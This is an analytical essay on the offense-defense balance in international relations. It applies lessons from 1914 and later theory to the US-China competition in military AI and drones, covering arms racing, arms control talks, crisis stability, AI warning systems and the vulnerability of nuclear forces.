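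Van Evera gives less weight to the fear of mobilizing late, and concludes that the war was preemptive "in some modest measure." Governments usually noticed a rival's secret mobilization within 6 to 18 hours, so a head start was worth four days at most. Germany also seems to have decided to attack when it learned of Russia's preparations against Austria, before it knew of the full mobilization. If so, better Russian plans might not have prevented the war. Van Evera finds a change in German plans more promising. An older German plan, to hold the border with France and make a limited attack on Russia, might have confined the war to Eastern Europe.

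### Alliances and German aims

In *1914 Revisited*, Sagan (1986) agreed that the war plans left little time for diplomacy, but argued that governments needed offensive plans to protect their allies. If Russia had only guarded its own border, Germany could have sent nearly its whole army against France and dealt with Russia later. A purely defensive Russian plan might therefore have made war more tempting to Germany.

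Part of this objection depends on the same belief it is meant to replace, that attack is easy. France needed a quick Russian attack only if it couldn't stop the Germans alone, and Van Evera thinks the French could have stopped them at the border if their army had stayed on the defensive. But he later accepted that peaceful states sometimes need offensive forces to defend others, as France needed them to help Czechoslovakia and Poland in 1938 and 1939. An offensive plan is therefore weak evidence that the planners think attack is easy.

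Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, disputes the premise that German leaders thought attack would be easy. Using newly available evidence, Lieber argues that they went to war "with eyes wide open," wanting to dominate Europe and knowing that the fighting would almost certainly be long and bloody. In Lieber's account, they had no blueprint for quick victory, didn't misjudge modern weapons, and weren't driven to attack by fear that their enemies would move first.

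Van Evera's quotations suggest otherwise, but some are poor evidence. The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, but a ruler might say that whatever he believed. A Bavarian diplomat's report that the general staff expected to beat France in four weeks is better evidence, though secondhand.

German leaders could also have expected a terrible war and started it anyway because they thought a later one would be worse. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg said during the war that the military had told him Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914, but not two years later. This explanation would preserve part of Van Evera's argument, since a stronger Russia threatened Germany's survival only if it could successfully invade. Snyder and Lieber debated what the new history means for such theories in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008).

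Lieber's evidence concerns Germany, so it doesn't rule out that Russian and French leaders feared losing a day. But if Germany wanted the war, Russian and French haste mattered much less. Belief in easy attack therefore better explains how quickly the crisis spread than why Germany was willing to fight. Leaders may also have been overconfident more generally. Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn*, concludes from recent historical work that leaders tend to exaggerate how well they can predict events and control risks.

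### Van Evera's wider test

Scholars developed much of the theory by studying 1914, so that case can't also be a fair test of it, as Levy and Vasquez point out in *The Outbreak of the First World War*. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, therefore examined modern Europe, ancient China and the United States. For Europe, he estimated whether conditions in each period favored attack or defense, which of these leaders thought they favored, and how much the great powers fought.

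| Period | Conditions favored | Leaders thought they favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–1890 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
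| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

In the table, the level of war was always low when leaders thought defenders had the advantage, and medium or high when they thought attackers did. But the table covers only eight periods, and one scholar made all the estimates already knowing when the wars had happened. Leaders' beliefs also differed from reality in only one period, the one that contains the First World War. The table's evidence that a false belief causes war therefore comes from the same case that inspired the theory.

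The estimates include diplomacy as well as weapons. From 1856 to 1871, for example, military changes helped both attackers and defenders, and Van Evera thinks attackers gained the advantage mainly because Britain stopped intervening on the continent. This let Prussia fight Denmark, Austria and France one at a time. Such cases are little help in predicting what a new technology will do.

The 1930s suggest that believing that attack is difficult can be dangerous too. Hitler believed in the power of attack, but the leaders of Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated it. They were less alarmed by German expansion than they should have been and were slow to unite against it.

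Van Evera considers the European test fairly strong and the other two weak. In China between 722 and 221 BCE, armies grew, siege engines improved, and war became far more common and brutal. The number of states fell from about 200 to one. But historians know too little about the period's politics to rule out other causes. The United States, protected by two oceans, fought other great powers three times in two centuries, while Britain, France, Russia and Germany averaged five such wars. Its democracy or its distance from its rivals could also explain the difference.

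### Can easy conquest deter?

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found nearly the opposite pattern. He judged the balance by how wars turned out, taking long wars of sieges and stalemates as signs of strong defense and short wars with decisive battles as signs of strong offense.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 | 4 |
| Wars per decade | 1.4 | 0.4 |
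| Median length | 6 years | About 5 months |

By this measure attack was easier in the later period, but the great powers fought each other far less. Fearon suggests that easy conquest made war too dangerous for rulers. Before the French Revolution, great-power monarchs who lost a war might lose a border town and go into debt, but none lost the throne. After Napoleon, a large enemy army could reach the capital after one or two battles. Fearon cites a study of the years 1815 to 1975, which found that 44 percent of regimes that started and lost a war fell violently during the war or within three years.

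Fearon gives an example in which a more dangerous war leaves more room for a deal. A ruler fears losing everything more than he wants to gain everything, and his satisfaction is the square root of his share of the territory. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal chances, its expected value to him is 0.5, the same as holding 25 percent of the territory in peace (√0.25 = 0.5). If an even split is also possible, and as likely as either extreme, the value rises to about 0.57, the same as holding 32 percent. Two such rulers would both prefer peace to the all-or-nothing war under any division from 25–75 to 75–25, but would both prefer it to the less dangerous war only from 32–68 to 68–32.

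Van Evera accepts that easy conquest could make leaders cautious but finds very few in history who responded that way. Fearon, however, points to Europe between 1890 and 1914, when belief in easy attack was strongest and the great powers stayed at peace. Van Evera's table groups those years with the First World War, so a mostly peaceful period is listed as one of high warfare.

Van Evera and Fearon also disagree about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage from 1816 to 1856. Van Evera thinks defenders did, because conservative governments had given up Napoleon's mass armies. Fearon replies that rulers still knew how to raise such armies, so a state that attacked with one should have had a large advantage over states that kept small armies. The political scientist Jack Levy complained in 1984 that scholars used the term "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including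 the ease of taking territory, the nature of the weapons and the incentive to strike first. The theory is hard to test when experts can't agree on which side had the advantage in the same peaceful decades.

Fearon's measure is also flawed, because stalemates can become rarer without attackers gaining any advantage over defenders. The diplomatic settlement after Napoleon may also explain much of the later peace. In his earlier study of military technology, Lieber concluded that perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

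The claim that belief in easy attack makes war likelier is plausible, but the evidence doesn't justify predicting a war from that belief alone. The belief probably raises the risk when leaders already want something they could take by force, or when they expect to be weaker later.

### Two nuclear powers and an ocean

Much of the fear in 1914 was of conquest. Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. American and Chinese leaders have no comparable reason to expect the other's army in their capital. An ocean separates them, and both have nuclear weapons, which Van Evera thinks make a great power almost impossible to conquer as long as it can retaliate. Neither country would lose ten miles of its homeland for each day it delayed calling up reservists. *World War I, in Theory* (2014), an article from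 the French institute Ifri, cites nuclear weapons as one reason to question whether the First World War should be so central to the study of international relations.

Distance also matters. Fearon reports that 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 involved countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. The United States and China are much farther apart, but Taiwan is only about 100 miles from the Chinese mainland. If Chinese leaders believed that AI made a landing on Taiwan easy, they might be tempted to try one. Such an attack would resemble Prussia's opportunistic wars of the 1860s more than the war that began out of mutual fear in 1914.

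An ocean can also make war abroad seem safe. Fearon notes that Britain, protected by the English Channel, has fought more than twice as many wars since 1815 as Germany, many of them on the edges of its empire. American leaders could likewise see a war over Taiwan as safe, except that it would risk a nuclear attack on the United States.

The German fear of decline could apply more easily to the United States and China, because it doesn't require a shared border. Chinese leaders might think AI will soon make Taiwan impossible to take, or American leaders might think it will soon make the island impossible to defend. Either government could then see a reason to act while it still had a chance. Before acting, it would also have to believe that it could succeed now and that the gain was worth the risk of nuclear war.

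Leaders could also discover too late what their own armed forces had planned. Bethmann Hollweg didn't know about the planned attack on Liège, and Russian ministers learned only during the crisis that they had no plan for a partial mobilization. An American president or a Chinese leader might likewise ask for a limited response and learn that the military had prepared only a large one.

Sagan's point about alliances applies to Taiwan too. To protect the island, American forces might plan to strike missile launchers on the Chinese mainland, even if their commanders thought AI had made defense easier. Chinese officials who saw only the plan could conclude that Washington thought attackers had the advantage.

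## Effects on arms racing

A belief that attack is easy can affect which weapons governments build years before any crisis, because each has to choose them by guessing what the other will do.

### How belief alone can start a buildup

Suppose two states each decide whether to arm or to restrain themselves. Each of them values the possible outcomes like this:

| | The other restrains itself | The other arms |
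|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Arm** | 2 | 1 |

Both states would be happiest if neither armed, but neither wants to be the only one without weapons. If a government thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and arming is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as arming if *p* is at least 50 percent.

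Suppose leaders come to believe that attack is easy, and they value being caught unprepared at −4 instead of 0 because it could mean losing a war. Restraint is now worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is the better choice only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. A government that is 70 percent sure its rival will show restraint would have done the same before but will now arm, although no weapon has changed. If both governments reason this way, each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

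The belief can also affect a government that doesn't share it. Suppose Beijing thinks defense is easy, so it needs to be only 50 percent sure of American restraint before it will forgo arming. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Washington believes attacking is easy and will arm, Beijing will arm too.

Trust stops mattering if arming while the other state restrains itself is worth more than 3. If it is worth 4, a state gains by arming whether the other restrains itself (4 instead of 3) or arms (1 instead of 0). A government might see its choice this way if it wants something it could take by force and thinks AI would help it do so.

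Fear of falling behind can change the numbers in the same way. If leaders think AI will decide which side is stronger, they may value being caught without it at −4 even if they expect it to help defenders more than attackers. This is another reason a buildup is poor evidence that leaders believe AI favors attackers. Alarm about a weaker rival would be better evidence, since such a rival is much more dangerous if attacking takes few resources.

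### The parade and the American response

In September 2025, Xi Jinping watched a military parade in Beijing with the leaders of Russia and North Korea. Chinese forces displayed several models of drones that could fly autonomously into battle alongside fighter jets. *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, New York Times, April 2026) reports, citing three American defense and intelligence officials, that the Pentagon then concluded its own combat drone program was behind China's.

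American officials pressed companies to do more. In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, the defense start-up Anduril began using a factory near Columbus, Ohio, to make drones that looked similar to the Chinese ones. A defense official described this as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

This is a clear case of one country reacting to another, but the reaction was modest. Anduril already had a production schedule, which the parade may have moved up by a few months. American leaders were also worried about drones before the parade. In a July 2025 memo quoted in Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up*, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that adversaries made millions of cheap drones a year and had "a head start" in small ones. He wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, with Indo-Pacific units given priority. Fox News' *Hegseth tears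 up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge* reports that he also let colonels and Navy captains buy and test drones on their own authority.

Fear of falling behind is enough to explain both the memo and the early production in Ohio. The officials complained that rivals had more or better drones, but none argued that drones make it cheaper to overcome a defense than to build one.

In the spring, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion in its fiscal 2027 budget for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. This nearly 240-fold increase for one office exaggerates the overall change. The total request for drones and defenses against drones was about $74 billion, and the Pentagon wanted to triple its spending on autonomous warfare, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense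 secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). The request covers defense as well as attack, and Congress can change it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In July 2026 Hegseth put most of the Pentagon's drone programs under one office. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) describes the move as an effort to keep pace with adversaries. The Pentagon memo that created the office, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, gave it oversight of both the Autonomous Warfare Group and a task force that defends against drones.

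On September 30 Hegseth announced that the office would prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), his main reason was that the Pentagon buys weapons too slowly to keep up with changes in war. He wants soldiers, engineers and companies to develop systems together and test them in exercises and, when possible, in combat. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him saying that Ukraine's lesson is "not that one type of drone wins wars," but that armed forces need a system built to adapt.

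Owen West and Max Strasiser, the two men preparing the command, wrote to companies in October that the United States could gain a new advantage by adapting faster than its adversaries. Their message, quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, reflects the same belief as the AI Acceleration Strategy, that faster adoption brings an advantage.

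Hegseth has also come closer to claiming an offensive advantage. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) quotes him as saying that cheap computing, superintelligence and commercial manufacturing have spread "low-cost, high-precision strike." According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), he argues in his memo on the preparations, called Project Agincourt, that cheap, precise weapons built in huge numbers now threaten the expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles the military has long relied on.

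This argument is about the cost of destroying things, so it bears on the offense-defense balance more directly than the January strategy does. But such weapons can help defenders as well as attackers. Agincourt, the battle that gave the project its name, is just as ambiguous. The English army had invaded France in 1415, but its archers shot from behind sharpened stakes at charging French knights.

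The command may not get all the powers Hegseth wants. The president can create it without a new law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and giving it its own budget and purchasing powers may require legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In December, the Pentagon planned to choose a nominee for commander by early January and open the command by October 2027, but support in Congress looked uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

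### Chinese reactions

Chinese commentary on the plan has been fairly measured. The Senate's armed services committee approved its own version of the command in July, and the PLA's official newspaper printed an assessment by Xie Hao of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations. Xie wrote that the American services coordinate their drone programs poorly, that a single command would help them fight together, and that it could worsen a global arms race in military AI. In October the commentator Zhang Xuefeng said on the Chinese news site China.com that the command was meant to break down barriers between the services. He thought making all their systems work together would take longer than opening the command.

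Neither commentator suggested that the command would make attack easier than defense. Xie expected it to help the United States gain an advantage on future battlefields, which is a claim about American strength. Victor Gao, of a Beijing think tank, also spoke about relative strength, but more combatively, at a conference in Malaysia shortly before Hegseth's announcement. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026).

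Two PLA officers, a colonel and a major, came closer to describing attack as cheap in a 2025 report on how drones affect the Party's political work in the armed forces. They predict that China's adversaries will use drones to kill enemy generals, because such strikes cost little and usually succeed. Gertz quotes this prediction in the second part of a column whose first part, *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅰ)*, presents the report as a sign that the PLA itself plans such strikes. The prediction concerns assassination and sabotage, and neither officer sets Chinese strategy.

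It is harder to show that Beijing has changed what it builds in response to the United States. In July 2026 Xi told the Politburo that the armed forces should make more use of autonomous technology and AI, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The speech came after the Pentagon's budget request, but Xi had been giving similar instructions since 2017, so he may have been continuing his own plan.

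### Other reasons to build

Companies that sell drones have an interest in the buildup. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, told the Times that the United States, China and Russia were all building AI weapons as a deterrent. Hegseth has since chosen Luckey, Elon Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a study of future war. They are supposed to identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions by the end of January 2027. Anduril may later sell weapons that fill gaps Luckey helped identify. In China, the government seems to be the one pressing companies. Frenkel and colleagues report that it uses financial incentives to get private companies to develop military AI.

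Bureaucratic politics may explain why the Pentagon chose to create a command. The day after Hegseth's speech, the Army ordered the creation of its own, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The Army may have been protecting its share of a growing budget, although its acting secretary wrote that he was following Hegseth's guidance. Rivalry within the Pentagon is a weaker explanation for why it wants so many drones than for who controls them.

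Economic competition would continue even if the United States and China were military allies. Dodge and Hochberg describe a US government committed to winning a race it sees as economic and technological. They cite a $500 billion plan for AI data centers and the cancellation of an export rule that officials said would stifle innovation. Armed forces can adapt the resulting AI models, but businesses have no use for drones that fly into battle beside fighter jets.

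The two governments also have conflicting aims. Dodge and Hochberg argue that competition over technology is really about politics, because China and the United States want different world orders and China is planning for an invasion of Taiwan. Qi, writing from Peking University, partly agrees, and thinks the competition could be worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each country hopes to use the technology to change the status quo in its favor, not just preserve it. In the game, this means valuing arming alone at more than 3.

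Taiwan probably explains more of the buildup than any belief about AI. If China wants to be able to take the island, it needs drones whatever the United States does, and the United States needs them too if it wants to stop China. Fear of falling behind explains much of the speed. A belief that AI favors attackers could strengthen both motives, since it would make Taiwan look easier to take and delay look more dangerous, but every American step since July 2025 can be explained without it.

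### Suboptimal arming

Charles Glaser, who helped define the offense-defense balance as a ratio of costs, uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a buildup that is "poorly matched" to the state's security environment (*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). By this standard, a state may be right to arm against a determined aggressor even if the aggressor responds by arming more, but it arms suboptimally if it frightens a peaceful rival for little benefit.

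In the game, the government that was 70 percent sure its rival would show restraint armed because it valued being caught unprepared at −4. If the true value was 0, restraint would have been worth 2.1 on average and arming only 1.7, so the false belief made the government worse off even before its rival reacted.

The Bulletin's main example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and urged their government to build more. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four and the United States about 40. The article also describes the American atomic bomb project, which many scientists joined for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany had decided in 1942 not to make an all-out effort. The article nevertheless argues that the scientists were right to press ahead given what they knew, so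 a buildup based on a mistake isn't necessarily a bad decision.

AI makes it easier to misjudge a rival's capabilities. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited in the Bulletin, warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and that others may then spend heavily to copy something that doesn't work. Rivals can't tell from a parade, for example, whether a drone can fight.

Still, the American drone buildup is hard to dismiss as a reaction to another imaginary missile gap. The Korea Times cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, so American drones would be useful even if China had exaggerated its own drone force. Which drones the United States builds matters more. Short-range drones that could sink ships off Taiwan would close the gap while threatening little on the Chinese mainland. Long-range drones that could find and destroy China's missile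 launchers would also close it, but they would give Beijing a much stronger reason to respond.

### Is "arms race" the right term?

Several scholars think the term "arms race" is misleading. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) lists some of their work, including Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* and an article by Stefka Schmid and colleagues on whether the competition is an innovation race instead. Dodge and Hochberg reject the comparison with weapons because, they argue, AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. They say an AI model largely wrote the section of their article that makes this argument.

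The objection is convincing for AI as a whole. A company that trains a better model to answer customers' questions isn't arming, even if an army later uses the model. The objection is much less convincing for autonomous drones, weapons that governments buy because their rivals have them. Even with drones, an arms race requires each side to respond to the other, and there is better evidence that the United States is responding to China than that China is responding to the United States.

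Describing AI competition as a race can affect policy. Abiri argues that such talk suits companies that want less regulation and politicians who want a simple story. Abiri also argues that leads in AI don't last. The gap in performance between American and Chinese AI systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. If a rival will soon catch up, arming alone is worth little more than mutual arming. Lowering the value of arming alone from 2 to 1 in the original game makes restraint the better choice even for a government that sees only a one-in-three chance that its rival will show restraint. But turning a good model into a working weapon takes time, so military leads could last longer than leads in model performance.

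### The dispute over arms control

An agreement to limit military AI could help if each government would prefer restraint but doubts the other. In the game, it would work by raising each side's estimate of *p*. Qi fears that without agreements the two countries could "win the race but lose security." He sees some common ground. The Pentagon already requires that commanders be able to exercise human judgment over the use of force and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. China also says military AI should stay under human control. Qi thinks even a vague joint principle on when armed forces may use AI weapons would be a start. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, also has an American and a Chinese author and proposes limits on the use of AI in national security.

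Dodge and Hochberg think any such agreement would be "a disastrous mistake." They expect the United States to obey it because American courts enforce treaties, and China to cheat because the Communist Party stands above the law. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements as precedents. They also think Beijing wants limits mainly because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips, and slowing everyone down would help it catch up.

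Their best argument is that compliance would be hard to verify. The same model can draft a legal brief or help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no difference. Verification matters most when a government is tempted to cheat. If arming alone is worth 4, mutual restraint is worth 3, and being caught subtracts 2 from the value of arming, cheating is the better choice whenever the chance of being caught is below 50 percent. Inspectors probably could not catch secret software changes that often.

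The argument is weaker against limits on hardware, because inspectors or satellites could count large drones or check that launchers stay away from a coast, even if nobody could tell how autonomous the drones were. Dodge and Hochberg's historical argument is also selective. They claim that treaties limited what Washington could learn about Soviet weapons, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors visit Soviet missile sites.

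Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to keep advanced chips and the tools to make them away from China, and to develop AI as fast as possible. Their own evidence shows how hard this is. They describe an alleged scheme to misrepresent the destination of restricted chips, and Chinese organizations that tried to rent computing power they weren't allowed to buy. They cite estimates that the West's control over key supplies will be half as effective in five to ten years. Denying China chips could slow its development of the most advanced models but would do less to limit cheap drones, which can run on simpler chips.

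### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. At a conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026, they agreed to develop an international instrument within two years. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

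Because some delegations objected to a mandate to "negotiate," the conference chose a weaker verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives the verb as "elaborate." The experts who draft the text will also recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said one was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

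Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which summarizes a Guardian report, lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. American delegates resisted binding rules but, unlike the Russians, worked toward a compromise. The convention requires consensus among its 128 members, so China could support a protocol while expecting others to block it. China's position is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own weapons, and Dodge and Hochberg would probably call that position a tactic.

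The effect of the rules on attack and defense could depend on what they ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Missile interceptors don't target people, so this ban could allow many air defenses while prohibiting some weapons that attackers would use against troops. It would also prohibit some weapons that defenders might use against soldiers landing on a beach.

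The experts have until 2028 to finish their work. The Pentagon plans to open its Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2027, and Hegseth wants the United States to dominate in small drones by the end of that year. Any rules would therefore have to cover weapons that American forces had already bought and trained with.

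## Effects on stability in a crisis

The weapons governments buy in peacetime affect how much their leaders fear a surprise attack once war seems possible. A crisis is stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first. Believing that AI favors attackers can make a crisis less stable, but mostly when leaders also believe that striking first gives a large advantage.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

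In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Suppose a government values peace at 1, a war in which it strikes first at *F*, and a war in which the enemy strikes first at *S*. If it thinks the enemy will attack with probability *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*) + *qS* on average, and striking is worth *F*. Waiting is better when *q* is below (1 − *F*)/(1 − *S*).

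| War after striking first (*F*) | War after being struck (*S*) | Waiting is better if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 44% |

When *F* is 0.4 and *S* is 0.3, the government should wait even if it thinks an attack is very likely, because it gains little by striking first. When *F* is 0.6 and *S* is 0.1, it should strike even if it thinks the enemy will probably hold back. The gap between the two values matters more than how good war looks overall. If AI raised the values from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.5, war would look better to the government whether or not it struck first, but the limit would fall only from 86 to 80 percent.

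Each government also has to consider the other's fear of being attacked. Suppose Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that Washington will attack for reasons of its own, and a further 20 percent chance that it will attack only because it fears a Chinese strike. If Beijing's limit is 44 percent, the total of 50 percent is enough to make it strike, though 30 percent would not have been. If its limit is 86 percent, it would not strike in either case. *F* and *S* are leaders' own estimates, so an exaggerated belief that AI favors attackers lowers the limit as much as a correct one.

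The two governments could still try to reach a deal, but Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a large enough first-strike advantage can make one impossible. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, whichever strikes first has a 60 percent chance of winning all of it, and each loses 0.15 by fighting. Each expects 0.45 from attacking first (0.6 − 0.15), so both would accept any peaceful division that gives each at least 0.45. If the first striker's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, each expects 0.65 from attacking first, and no division can give both that much.

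No peaceful bargain is stable once the first-strike advantage exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. The advantage is the difference between a state's chance of winning when it strikes first and its chance when its enemy does. In the example, the advantage rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the combined costs stay at 0.3. If each state expected war to cost it 0.5, for a combined 1.0, they could agree on any division from 30–70 to 70–30, even with the larger advantage. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages more often contribute to war by narrowing the range of possible deals than by eliminating it.

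### A crisis over Taiwan

In a crisis over Taiwan, both sides would depend on satellites, radars and computer networks to find ships and launchers hundreds of miles away. A force that lost them might have plenty of missiles but not know where to aim. If commanders on both sides think that whoever loses its sensors first will lose the war, their situation is like the one in which *F* is 0.6 and *S* is 0.1.

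Fearon discusses surprise attack again in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about AI that could match or exceed people at most mental tasks. He thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He recommends protecting conventional missiles as nuclear powers protect nuclear ones, by putting them on submarines, trucks and bombers that are hard to find.

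Both sides could become more patient if the United States scattered its missiles. Suppose this raises the value to the United States of being struck first from 0.1 to 0.4. The highest chance of a Chinese attack at which it would still wait then rises from 44 to 67 percent. A Chinese first strike would also achieve less. If its value to Beijing falls from 0.6 to 0.4, China's limit rises to 67 percent too.

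In their *Introduction* to a set of articles on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) point out that China tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007 and that some warning systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If China destroyed a satellite to stop American ships from finding targets, American leaders might think it was trying to hide a nuclear launch. An American strike on the PLA's missile networks could cause the same fear in Beijing.

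It is less clear how much either side could gain by attacking computer networks first. According to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate that a very advanced AI might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to retaliate in kind. Publicly known cyber operations have achieved far less. Sulmeyer (2026) attributes this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* to three characteristics that have limited most such operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change some of these characteristics more than others.

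Cyberattacks might discourage a first strike, because a commander who suspects that an enemy is inside their networks can't be confident that a complicated opening attack will work. Fearon thinks this could be a "mild force for peace" if both sides are about equally exposed. But if one side thought it could remove every intruder from its own networks and shut down the enemy's, it would have more reason to strike first. An intruder might also lose its access when the target updates its software, which would be a reason to use that access early.

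### Warnings and false alarms

Leaders also have to estimate how likely an attack is, and AI could help or mislead them. Suppose American leaders think there is a 5 percent chance that China is about to attack. An AI warning system detects 99 percent of real preparations, but it also raises an alarm 10 percent of the time when no attack is coming, because a large military exercise looks much like an invasion. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is 34 percent. If a second system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, the chance rises to 84 percent, which is far above a limit of 44 percent and just below a limit of 86 percent.

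However, the two systems might easily make the same mistakes. Horowitz points out that engineers would have to train a nuclear warning system on simulated data, because there are hardly any real attacks to learn from. If both systems learned from the same simulations, the second alarm might add almost no evidence, and the chance of an attack would still be about 34 percent. Leaders who treated the alarms as independent could start a war by mistake.

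In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the system had malfunctioned and didn't report an attack. Horowitz worries that an officer who trusted AI too much might be less likely to question such a warning, or that a military might remove the officer from the decision altogether. But AI could also recognize a real launch sooner and give leaders more time to decide. Trinkunas and Lin add that AI could help leaders distinguish real signals from noise in a crisis.

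Faster fighting would leave American and Chinese leaders less time to make decisions. According to Horowitz, a government that fears losing a conventional war before it can make a reasoned decision may plan to launch nuclear weapons as soon as it detects an attack, or let local commanders launch them. Either plan makes a false alarm more dangerous.

### Could AI expose China's nuclear forces?

Chang (2021) simulated a nuclear war between the United States and China to see how AI would affect the tracking of land-based mobile nuclear forces. In the simulation, the United States aims for a "splendid" first strike, one that destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before it can retaliate. Chang found that AI reduced the area American nuclear weapons would have to destroy to achieve this by a factor of 10 to 100.

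Better tracking can greatly shrink the area where a mobile launcher might be. A truck moving at 30 miles an hour could be anywhere within 15 miles of where a sensor saw it half an hour ago, an area of about 700 square miles. If the sensor saw it five minutes ago, the area is only about 20 square miles. Real launchers can reach less of these areas because they need usable roads.

In the simulation, the reduction was enough for an American strike to succeed when Chinese forces were on low to medium alert. Forces on higher alert are usually more dispersed and readier to fire, so China would have a reason to scatter its launchers at the first sign of trouble. American commanders might see the dispersal as preparation for an attack, or as the loss of their only chance to destroy the launchers, and either interpretation would give them a reason to act quickly too.

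Chang writes that China has countermeasures but still predicts greater nuclear tensions. If China had ten convincing decoys for every launcher, for example, the United States would have to strike 11 times as much area, which would cancel a tenfold reduction in that area but not a hundredfold one. Fearon also suggests hiding weapons deep underground or keeping bombers in the air. Some countermeasures would create new dangers. Fearon thinks a nuclear power that feared for its missiles might hide small nuclear weapons inside the enemy's country.

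Horowitz writes that to destroy China's mobile launchers, American forces would have to track them simultaneously across a large country, pass their locations to the weapons, and hit them before they moved, while China tried to hide them. At sea, China's missile submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, where sensors could detect them. But Horowitz thinks this would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. Underwater drones are also limited by their size, power supply, and difficulty communicating.

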